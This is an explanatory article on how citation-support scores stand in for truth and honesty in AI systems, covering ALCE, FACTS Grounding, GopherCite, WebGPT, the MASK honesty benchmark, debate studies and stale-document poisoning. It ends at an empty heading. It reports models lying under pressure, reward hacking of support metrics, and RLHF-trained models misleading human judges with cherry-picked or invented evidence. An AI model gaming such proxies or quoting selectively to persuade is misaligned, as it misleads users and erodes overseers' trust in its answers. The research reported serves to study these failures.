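# Agreement with sources as a stand-in for honesty in AI systems, and how it fails

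## How an answer is scored against its sources, and what the score leaves out

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. To make false statements rarer and easier to catch, developers often have a model work from documents and cite them. They can then score an answer by comparing each sentence with the text it cites and counting the sentences that the text supports, and rank models by their scores. Many tests and some training methods use this kind of scoring.

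This comparison measures support, which is whether the cited or supplied text states what the answer states. Research papers also call it faithfulness, groundedness or citation correctness. Support differs from both truth and honesty. A claim is true if it matches the world, whatever any document contains. A model is honest if it asserts what it takes to be true and does not mislead readers about its grounds, so an honest model can still be wrong. People often read a high support score as a sign of truth or honesty because both are harder to measure. Used this way, the score is a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure or reward in place of the thing they want.

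### From question to cited answer

Most systems that cite sources use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches passages and the language model writes its answer from them. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, followed this sequence when they built ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations (a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method). For two of their three question sets, they cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words. A retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question. The top few, usually five, go into the model's prompt as a numbered list, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model then writes its answer and puts one or more passage numbers after each sentence.

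The retriever limits how well a model can answer from its sources. On ASQA, ALCE's set of ambiguous factual questions, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the expected answers. When the passages lack an answer, a model may rely on what it learned in training and cite a passage anyway.

### Three ways to score support

The simplest method is to search the passages for the answer's exact wording. One such measure is the copy share, the fraction of the answer's words that lie inside word-for-word matches with the passages. Exact matching exposes invented quotations with very little computation. It fails on paraphrases and on small edits that reverse the meaning, since a copied sentence with a "not" inserted still matches almost completely. Similarity measures such as BERTScore allow for different wording by comparing lists of numbers that reflect the words' meanings.

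An entailment checker handles both problems better. It is a model that estimates whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, a task known as natural language inference. Gao and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter checker called TRUE, with the cited passages as the premise and the answer's sentence as the hypothesis. The checker outputs 1 if it judges that the sentence follows from the passages and 0 if not. Gao and colleagues linked this check to Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a framework by Rashkin and colleagues. In AIS terms, an output of 1 means that the sentence is true "based solely on" the cited passages.

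Newer work gives the same task to a general-purpose language model with written grading instructions. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes this change and a parallel move to scoring smaller units. One method, ALiiCE, splits an answer into single claims and scores each claim's citations. Another reason to prefer a language model as judge is that it can read longer sources. Most of the older checkers accept at most 512 words, according to *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024), while a cited web page can run to thousands.

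### Citation recall and precision

ALCE turns the checker's outputs into two percentages. The function φ(P, s) equals 1 when the checker classifies passages P as entailing sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations support. A sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and φ = 1 for the combined text of its cited passages, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help support their sentences. A citation c scores 1 if its sentence s scored 1 for recall and c is not irrelevant. It counts as irrelevant only if c alone does not support the sentence (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other cited passages support it without c (φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1).

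Take an invented answer of four sentences about a small town.

| Sentence | Cites | Do the cited passages entail it? | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The town has 48,000 inhabitants. | passage 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| It dates from 1850 and its railway from 1871. | passages 2 and 3 | yes, but only together | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| A paper mill is the largest employer. | passage 4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
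| Visitor numbers are rising fast. | passage 5 | no | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Precision is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Passage 2 gives only the founding date, so it cannot support its sentence alone. Passage 3 cannot either, so the sentence needs both passages and both keep their point.

Now suppose passage 1 reports a census from twenty years ago and the town has since grown to 61,000. The first sentence is false, but the passage still entails it, so recall stays at 75% and precision at 80%.

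Gao and colleagues found that a system could get almost perfect citation scores by returning the top passage word for word and citing it. ALCE therefore also scores fluency and correctness. Returning the whole passage does badly on fluency because it is unnaturally long, and returning only its first two sentences does badly on correctness because they cover too few of the expected answers. But the correctness score needs a list of expected answers, which most real questions do not have.

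### Five questions about a cited claim

A reader who meets a claim with a citation can ask five separate things about it.

- Existence: is there such a source?
- Support: does the source state the claim?
- Truth: is the claim right, and is it still right today?
- Reliance: did the model get the claim from that source?
- Honesty: does the model itself take the claim to be true?

A support score measures only whether a source backs a claim. Some setups all but guarantee that the source exists, because a model that picks from numbered passages can hardly invent one. A model that writes its own references can invent them, so a checker has to find the document before comparing it with the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that searches the web and reads full texts, including PDFs, to see whether the cited material backs the claim. On the paper's 950 opening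 questions about law, research, medicine and coding, the best setup (Claude Opus 4.5 with web search) still had a hallucination rate of about 30%.

Readers most easily misread the score by taking it as a measure of truth. Gao and colleagues themselves write that citation recall "entails a well-supported and truthful answer", though their definition only ensures that the answer is well supported. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping support and truth separate. They reserve the word "hallucination" for output that disagrees with the model's input or training data, and treat factual correctness as a different problem with different remedies. The table below adapts their examples about the Summer Olympics.

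| | The answer is true | The answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| The passage supports it | The passage places the 2024 Games in Paris, and so does the answer. | A passage from 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host, and an answer written in 2026 repeats it. |
| The passage does not support it | The passage places the 2024 Games on Mars, and the answer gives Paris. | The passage gives Paris, and the answer gives Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. |

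A support score gives full marks to the top row and none to the bottom row. Supported falsehoods appeared early, for instance in the answers of GopherCite, a DeepMind model rewarded for verbatim quotes. Right answers without support are also common. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had people label each step of models' written reasoning about supplied documents. Of the reasoning chains with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% ended in the correct answer. The sample consists of hard cases on which automatic judges had disagreed, so the figure is not a general rate.

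Reliance concerns where the answer came from. In one of ALCE's baselines, ChatGPT answered from memory, and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence, so those passages could not have produced the answer. Citation recall on ASQA was still 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when the model was given the passages, and each sentence that passed the citation check received full credit. The low figure mostly reflects the difficulty of finding a matching passage after the answer is written. A better search tool would raise it without changing where the answers came from. To establish reliance, researchers have to intervene, for instance by altering a passage and asking the question again.

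### Honesty and accuracy

Honesty needs its own measurement because it depends on what the model believes to be true. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many supposed honesty tests measure accuracy, so a model with more knowledge appears more honest. Their benchmark separates the model's belief B, its statement S and the true answer T. They find B by asking a neutral question three times, plus two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters, and checking that the answers are consistent. They get S by putting the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient, such as drafting a press statement. The model is accurate if B = T. It lies if S differs from B and it intends the reader to believe S; the scenarios are built to include that intent. Evasive answers and omissions do not count as lies.

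Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Ten models prominent in early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. Those models are old now, and "belief" here means only a consistent answer given without pressure. MASK also does not test citations, but its notation is still useful for describing a support score, which compares the model's statement (S) with a document and uses neither the model's belief (B) nor the truth (T).

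### Why developers adopted support anyway

The reasons for scoring answers against their sources are mostly practical. Human grading is expensive and hard to reproduce, which was Gao and colleagues' main argument for automating it. Readers can also check for themselves whether a source supports an answer. Gao and colleagues chose 100-word passages partly because people can verify a short passage more easily than a whole web page.

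The main reason to score whether sources support an answer, rather than whether the answer is true, is probably that this doesn't require a list of correct answers. Scoring truth requires an outside authority on what is true, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and sometimes controversial. A support score uses only the text the model received, so it works on a company's own contracts or yesterday's news, where nobody has written down the right answers. If the documents are good, the score also tracks truth fairly well. And someone who asks what a contract provides wants an answer the contract supports, which is exactly what the score measures.

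### Current tests of support

FACTS Grounding tests only whether a response is supported by the document supplied with the request. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each containing a document of up to 32,000 tokens (word fragments), a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. Language models judge the responses and fail any response with even one claim that needs support from the document but lacks it. They also fail responses that dodge the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model could otherwise "hack" the measure with vague replies, for example that wind energy is clean "but it has some challenges too".

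Google DeepMind called the original result a "Factuality score", although the procedure never checks whether the document is right. A model that detects an error in the document can get full marks for repeating it as instructed, and risks failing if it corrects the error using information from outside the document.

The second version, from December 2025, is one of four parts of a larger suite, and the other parts check answers against known facts. The parts rank models differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the newer Gemini 3 Pro on grounding, 74.2% to 69.0%, but trailed it on factual questions answered from memory, 63.2% to 76.4%. In the latest grounding ranking found, from 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

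Vectara, a company that sells RAG systems, runs a similar leaderboard. Models summarize articles, a detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The company has since added a language-model judge that works from human-labelled examples of hallucination. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) attributes this change to the limits of existing detectors.

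### How well checkers agree with people

All these scores depend on the checker, and its agreement with human graders varies widely by task. Agreement was fairly good on ALCE's short passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.698 for citation recall and 0.525 for citation precision (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

Real web citations are harder to check. Zhang and colleagues ran seven checkers on 12,681 pairs of statements and citations that people had graded as full, partial or no support. The best checker, an entailment model much like ALCE's, correlated with the human grades at 0.604, and the weakest at 0.108. Partial support caused the most trouble. In one example, the statement says that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia and describes its location, but the source confirms only the humidity. Three checkers gave that pair inconsistent scores.

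For FACTS Grounding, Cheng and colleagues compared candidate judges with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision, recall and accuracy figures imply that the human raters found 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. The number of mistakes each judge made can be calculated from the same figures.

| Judge | Used in | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) |
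|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | version 1 | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | version 2 | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | version 2 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy of any judge in the comparison, 80.9%, because it passed nearly everything and most responses were grounded. The newer judges catch far more ungrounded responses but also fail more grounded ones. The change of judges probably explains much of the drop in scores between the first and second versions of the benchmark, which use the same prompts. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a self-reported 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first version, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% on the second. Grounding scores are therefore best used to rank models under the same set of judges, and small gaps between models mean little.

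Human judgment is also an imperfect standard. *CiteGuard* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a related task, identifying which paper a passage of scientific text cites, people were right 69.2% of the time and an AI agent 68.1%.

### When the score becomes a reward

Developers can also train a model on a support score. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer. To keep the first model from producing strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the starting model. Direct preference optimization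 (DPO) uses no separate reward model. It takes pairs of better and worse answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse, with the starting model as the reference point.

Rewarding support can be useful. When Pham and colleagues added a signal for supported reasoning steps to reinforcement learning, the final answers also became more accurate. The danger is reward hacking, where a model scores well on a proxy while doing worse at what the proxy stands for.

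ALCE includes a mild test of optimizing for citation scores, without any training. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. In the sample that people also graded, automatic recall on ASQA rose by 8.6 points and human-judged recall by 4.6, so people confirmed roughly half of the gain. On ELI5, a set of how and why questions, they confirmed 8.9 points of a 10.2-point gain. Correctness did not improve on either dataset. Over the full ASQA set, automatic recall rose from 73.6% to 84.8%, while the share of expected answers that the responses contained went from 40.4% to 40.2%. On ELI5, recall rose from 51.1% to 69.3% and correctness fell from 12.0% to 11.4%.

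## GopherCite: a model rewarded for verbatim quotes

DeepMind trained a model on this kind of reward a year before ALCE. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) tried to shift some of the fact-checking from readers to the model, which had to attach an exact quote from a web page to each answer. They called the system GopherCite, after Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter language model they started from.

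In the longer term, the project was also meant to support debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving, who works on debate and was one of the project's supervisors, told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that such arguments have to end in facts a person can check, and that common knowledge supplies too few of them. Quotes from documents would supply many more.

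### From a web search to an exact quote

GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and collects up to ten pages. The model receives long extracts from these pages, with no filter for unreliable sites, and writes a single string containing an answer, the title of a page and a quote from that page.

The answer comes before the quote. If c stands for the retrieved pages, the probability of a response is the product of two factors:

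P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quote | answer, question, c)

The second factor means that the model picks a quote to suit an answer it has already written.

Once GopherCite opens a quote, a program rules out every next token that would break the word-for-word match with the source pages. The program was a prototype with some gaps, so training also penalized quotes that did not match. Even without the program, the model quoted its sources exactly about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

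An exact quote shows that the words exist, but not that the answer came from them, which is the question of reliance described above. Filan objected that the training seemed to reward the model for confabulating convincing evidence. Irving replied that the model has the page in its input when it writes the answer, and that finding an answer's real origin is a job for interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Menick and colleagues also state that they do not attempt to guarantee that the quote reflects why the model gave its answer.

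### What the raters and the reward model could see

Menick and colleagues first prompted Gopher with a few worked examples and paid raters to pick out the good responses. They fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 of these to teach it the format. Raters then chose the better of two responses to the same question and judged each response on two criteria.

- Plausible: the answer is a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question.
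- Supported: the quote is enough to convince the rater that the whole answer is true.

The second definition mentions truth, but raters had little means of judging it. The instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct and to look nothing up. The screen showed the page's title and the quote, without a link. Raters could reject an answer they happened to know was false, but otherwise they could judge only whether the quote supported the answer.

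Menick and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model to predict these judgments from 33,242 rated pairs. People rated 27,425 of the pairs, and the researchers generated the other 5,817 automatically from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. Some of the generated pairs contrasted a real quote with random sentences, so that the reward model would learn to score irrelevant evidence lower. When the researchers rated 50 of the generated pairs themselves, they agreed with the automatic label 87% of the time.

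The reward model receives the question, the answer, the title and the chosen quote, but not the rest of the page. Menick and colleagues designed it this way to give it the same information as a human user. A quote taken out of context can therefore look sound. Suppose a page reads, "Guidebooks long claimed that the bridge opened in 1890. Town records show that it opened in 1894." GopherCite could answer "1890" and quote the words "the bridge opened in 1890". The quote is exact and states the answer, but the correction is in the next sentence, which neither the rater nor the reward model would receive.

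### Reranking, reinforcement learning and abstention

Menick and colleagues used the reward model in three ways. The first was reranking, in which GopherCite writes many candidate responses, each from one of the retrieved pages, and returns the one with the highest reward. Gao and colleagues later reranked four answers in the same way, using a citation score. The second was reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward alongside a KL penalty. The third was abstention, in which the system replies "I don't know" whenever the best response scores below a threshold.

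The table gives the share of responses that raters found both plausible and supported. The Natural Questions subset has 115 factual questions that people typed into Google, and the ELI5 subset has 121 requests for explanations from Reddit.

| Version | Natural Questions subset | ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first response | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first response | 60.9% | 46.3% |
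| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

The best results, 80% and 67%, have margins of error of six to seven points. Answers and evidence chosen by people scored 83.5% on the Natural Questions subset. Reranking raised scores more than reinforcement learning, which lowered the best-of-64 score on Natural Questions. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning made the candidates more alike, which left less variety to choose from. When the system declined about a third of the questions, the scores on the rest rose to 90% and 80%. The reward model therefore predicted well which responses raters would accept.

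Raters can accept an answer that is incorrect. DeepMind's announcement of the system, *GopherCite* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022), describes the 80% as the share of factual questions answered "correctly" and with satisfactory evidence, although the raters had judged only plausibility and support. Filan asked how many of the plausible and supported answers were true. Irving thought false ones were quite infrequent but said the team had not computed a good estimate.

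GopherCite's answers could also be supported by their quotes without answering the question. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside. The quote said the same, so raters marked the answer as supported, but also as implausible because it didn't explain why. On ELI5, the share of plausible answers from the reinforcement-learning version fell as the number of candidates grew.

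### Supported answers that were false

Menick and colleagues did measure truth on one set of questions, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. A model that imitates human text is likely to repeat the misconception, and the largest models Lin and colleagues tested were generally the least truthful. They judged answers by literal truth about the real world, so a statement that holds only within a story or a belief system counts as false. They scored informativeness as well as truthfulness, because "No comment" counts as truthful but not informative. Their human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully, and the best model answered 58% truthfully.

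One group of raters judged GopherCite's answers together with their quotes. Others judged the same answers without the quotes, using TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

| | Plausible and supported | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | – | 31.0% | 82.2% | 21.2% |
| GopherCite | 59.3% | 22.4% | 96.9% | 22.2% |

Quoting barely increased the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The share that were truthful, whether or not they were informative, fell by almost nine points, partly because plain Gopher more often gave replies without content, which cannot be false. Only 22.4% of the answers were truthful, so at least 36.9% were plausible and supported but not truthful. That is more than six in ten of the answers that passed the support test. Lin and colleagues chose their questions to trip models up, so the rate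 on ordinary questions should be much lower. Reinforcement learning cannot have caused these results, because the version tested used only fine-tuning and reranking.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page stating that the drink's slogan is "it gives you wings". The quote supports a claim about an advertisement, but the answer is a claim about the drink. A strict entailment checker should reject this inference, yet the raters accepted it. Their comments suggest that they knew the answer was not literally true. Menick and colleagues note that the training data had not covered such cases.

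In another case, GopherCite was asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and it answered "burn them". The quote came from a page titled *Fahrenheit 451* and described Guy Montag, a fireman whose job is to burn banned books and the houses where they are hidden. Nothing in the quote shows that Montag is a character in a novel. Readers could tell only if they recognized the title, though the rest of the page would have made it obvious.

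Raters did reject some of GopherCite's answers. For example, when it explained the lines on a palm with a joke from a satirical page ("you are a heartless pig"), they marked the answer as neither plausible nor supported.

Menick and colleagues see a deeper problem than careless rating, which is that requiring a quote favors a false answer when no one has refuted it in writing. Hardly anyone writes a page to deny that Red Bull makes people grow wings, so the model has nothing to quote in support of the denial. The slogan is easy to find, and it looks enough like evidence that a rater may accept it. When a misconception is common enough that someone has debunked it, the model can quote the rebuttal. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it" and quoted an article refuting the 10% myth.

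The argument slightly overstates the Red Bull case, because a page listing the drink's ingredients could support the answer "caffeine". It is more convincing for questions whose only honest answer is a denial. The system could decline such questions, but it does so only when the reward model gives its answer a low score. That model learned from raters who had not been trained on slogans and fiction.

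### WebGPT and the limits of quoting

OpenAI had published a similar system three months earlier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser, where it could search Bing, follow links and save quotes. WebGPT collects quotes and then writes its answer from them, whereas GopherCite writes the answer first. The instructions to WebGPT's raters also stressed trustworthy sources.

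On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. The comparison with GopherCite is rough because the base models and raters differed, but it suggests that a model can quote sources and still score better than GopherCite did. Nakano and colleagues attribute WebGPT's results to Bing's filtering and their instructions about sources. WebGPT still quoted very unreliable pages at times. One answer included the claim that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

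Nakano and colleagues also warned that their procedure rewards a model for choosing the references that raters will find convincing, even if these do not fairly represent the evidence. They added that citations make answers look more authoritative, so users may rely on them too much. Menick and colleagues list similar limits for GopherCite:

- Unreliable pages. A list of approved sites would not solve this, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list covers every subject.
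- Cherry-picked quotes. A study can look convincing to a reader who does not know that several others failed to replicate it.
- Contested claims. The model may present one side, or the majority view, as settled fact.
- Claims that no short quote can support. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, one would have to go through the occupations of all of them. Other claims need several quotes and an argument that connects them.

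Cherry-picking was mostly a prediction in 2022, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed it in an experiment reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using a reward model that imitated human verdicts. People had three minutes to judge each answer. They approved more answers after the training, although the model was barely more often correct. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. GopherCite's exact quotes would prevent a model from inventing evidence, but it could still quote selectively. Three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, and more patient readers would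 probably have caught more errors.

### What became of the proposed remedies

Menick and colleagues proposed handling the Red Bull problem through dialogue, in which a model could ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement. They also suggested red teaming, in which people or other models search for questions that make the system fail. Their main hope for handling unreliable pages and cherry-picked quotes was debate, since an opponent could quote the passages the first model left out. They thought contested claims would need social research as well.

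DeepMind tried dialogue and red teaming within months. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that determines when to search and shows the user a fragment of a web page as evidence. When it gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time. Some of the researchers also fact-checked 100 Sparrow conversations, ignoring the evidence it had shown, and rated around 80% of the answers true or mostly true. GopherCite had lacked this kind of check on ordinary questions, though the Sparrow researchers were grading their own system.

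Red teaming suggested that evidence can also make a model less safe. People trying to make Sparrow break its rules succeeded in only 8% of conversations, but training had not reduced violations of some rules, including those against medical advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suspect this was partly because Sparrow often found convincing support for prohibited answers on the web. Sparrow still used one fragment at a time, and they did not study whether its sources were trustworthy. They listed "correct" rather than "honest" as a goal because their methods did not address honesty directly.

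Debate has been tested more thoroughly, and many of the tests reuse GopherCite's idea of the verified quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges saw highlighted quotes that the debaters could select but not alter. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used weaker models as judges and told them to trust only quotes that matched the article exactly.

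*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared debate with "consultancy", where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. Consultancy resembles GopherCite because the judge sees only one side's quotes. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Consultants assigned the wrong answer often quoted passages that seemed to support it and avoided those that would have shown it was wrong. Having an opponent therefore appears to prevent much of the harm from cherry-picking. Most of the errors in debates occurred because the debater with the right answer argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotes. In other cases the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, as Menick and colleagues had expected.

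*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the method to contested claims and found that it helped judges assess them. Its debaters lose points for unverified evidence, but their instructions make winning the main objective, ahead of "absolute honesty". The judge therefore has to work out which side is right from two sets of quotes chosen to persuade.

Human judges do not always manage this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (October 2026) reports how judges of debates about short stories explained their decisions. For one story, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who did not. For another, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest: 12 of 19 were right, compared with 31 of 41. No type of reasoning protected the judges from the biases being studied.

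## Sources that were right once: outdated guidance and retracted papers

Some sources are accepted when they are published but later become outdated or are found to be wrong, unlike the Red Bull slogan and the plot of *Fahrenheit 451*, which were never true. Medical guidelines change, courts overrule earlier decisions, and journals retract papers. The old text often stays online unchanged, and an answer that repeats it can still get a perfect support score.

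### When an outdated document replaces a correct answer

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often an outdated document makes a model give up a correct answer. They used dated official sources to collect 317 cases in which the right answer had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in platform policy and 60 in software. For each case they wrote a question, the current answer and the old answer, then added two short documents in the same format, one supporting each answer.

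The model first answers the question without a document. If it is right, it gets the question again with the outdated document. Ahmed and colleagues call the model "poisoned" on that question if it no longer gives the current answer.

poisoning rate = (questions right without a document but wrong with the outdated one) / (questions right without a document)

The rate excludes questions that the model gets wrong at the start, so it measures only the harm done by the document. The table shows the results for two small open models on medical questions, with four ways of presenting the outdated document.

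| Presentation | Llama-3.1-8B (53 questions) | Qwen2.5-7B (51 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 30% | 37% |
| Year and the label "most current" | 34% | 61% |
| Year and an instruction to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| Year, label and instruction | 66% | 76% |

The model had instructions to follow the document when it conflicted with prior knowledge. FACTS Grounding similarly requires models to answer only from the supplied text, so a poisoned model is behaving much as a grounding test requires.

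With both the label and the instruction, four open models lost between 17% and 91% of their correct answers, depending on the model and the subject. All four lost the largest share in medicine, and three lost the smallest share in software. Larger models did not consistently do better. In medicine, the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost 91% and the 8-billion one lost 66%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law and 4 of 33 in software and policy, though these samples are small.

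Each document in the study contained only a year and a single recommendation. Real web pages give a model more information, sometimes including a notice that newer guidance exists, so these rates may not carry over to working search systems.

### One reversal from start to finish

In *Chevron* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that courts should defer to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. It overruled that decision in *Loper Bright* (2024). Ahmed and colleagues mention this reversal as an example. The steps below apply their procedure to it, using an invented question and invented answers.

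1. The question is whether a federal court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A model that knows about *Loper Bright* answers no, because the court has to interpret the law itself.
2. The model gets the question again, with a line labelled as documentation from 1984 which states that courts defer to the agency.
3. The model now answers yes and cites the line.
4. The answer follows from the line, so an entailment checker gives φ = 1, and citation recall and precision are both 100%.
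5. Had the model kept its first answer and cited the same line, φ would have been 0 and so would recall.

The support score therefore ranks the wrong answer above the right one. The 1984 line supports the true claim that courts deferred to agencies in 1984, but the model turned this into a claim about the present. A careful human grader might object to that, but the function φ(P, s) takes only the passages and the sentence as inputs, not the date of the question.

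### Dates compared with stated limits

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can use dates to decide if a document still applies. They took 50 reversals with a known changeover date and kept the old document, the question and the answer options fixed. They changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, from a day when the document was still valid to a day when it was not. Their measure, the applicability gap, is the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. It is 1 for a model that always switches correctly and 0 for one that ignores the date.

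In two more versions of the test, the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | Limit stated in a sentence | Limit stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Even the two large models switched from the old answer to the new one in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when given dates alone, but they switched almost every time when given a stated limit. A stated limit makes the task much easier because the model only has to compare two dates, whereas with dates alone it has to know from training that the guidance changed. Since a publication date only shows when a text appeared, somebody still has to record when it stopped applying.

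A test on European Union law had a similar result. The EU publishes corrigenda, official corrections to errors in its laws. The French text of one directive, for example, required employers to keep certain records for at least one year, until a corrigendum changed this to two. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When each version was dated and the correction was labelled as a corrigendum, the four larger models chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time, and the smallest chose it 65% of the time. Gracia co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses, and an AI model did nearly all the study's reading and grading.

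A model can classify a document as outdated and still follow it. When Ahmed and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded. In a separate prompt that told it to follow the document, it still gave up 35 of 53 correct answers. But it also labelled 39 of the 87 current documents as superseded, so the label is weak evidence of what the model believed, and therefore of whether it was dishonest when it repeated outdated claims.

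### How often search returns outdated pages

Outdated documents can poison answers only if search tools retrieve them. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 96,124 questions about facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. The study's search engine contained both the old and new versions of the articles. Without weighting by date, its top five results included an outdated document for 88% of questions and a current one for 87%.

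They then ranked older documents lower. Hits on outdated documents fell to 50%, but hits on current documents also fell, from 87% to 70%. These rates are probably higher than on the open web, because the researchers deliberately stocked the collection with old versions.

An outdated passage can mislead a model even when the model also has the current one. Ouyang and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B one current passage and six irrelevant ones, and it answered 92.6% of questions correctly, answered 4.6% wrongly and declined the rest. When they replaced one of the irrelevant passages with an outdated one, it answered 79.8% correctly and 15.9% wrongly, even though the prompt included today's date, the date of each passage and an instruction to prefer the newest information. A support score would not catch these errors, because the wrong answers can cite the outdated passage.

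### Ranking by date

The remedy Ahmed and colleagues tested is a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model reads them. It gives each document a score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

Similarity measures how close the document is in meaning to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 0.1 if the document contains explicit language about replacing earlier guidance, and 0 otherwise.

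Suppose the collection contains only a *Chevron* page from 1984 with a similarity of 0.8 and a *Loper Bright* page from 2024 with a similarity of 0.7. The old page scores 0.40 and the new page 0.85, or 0.95 if the new page mentions the overruling. If someone swapped the dates by mistake, the old page scores 0.90 and the new one at most 0.45.

With accurate dates, the re-ranker reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in law and medicine. The largest drop was from 64% to 54%, and the poisoning rate stayed above 50% in all four comparisons. The collection contained two outdated documents and one current one for each question, which made the task hard. Without dates, the gains were at most 4 points and none was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document.

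### When the model's memory is the older source

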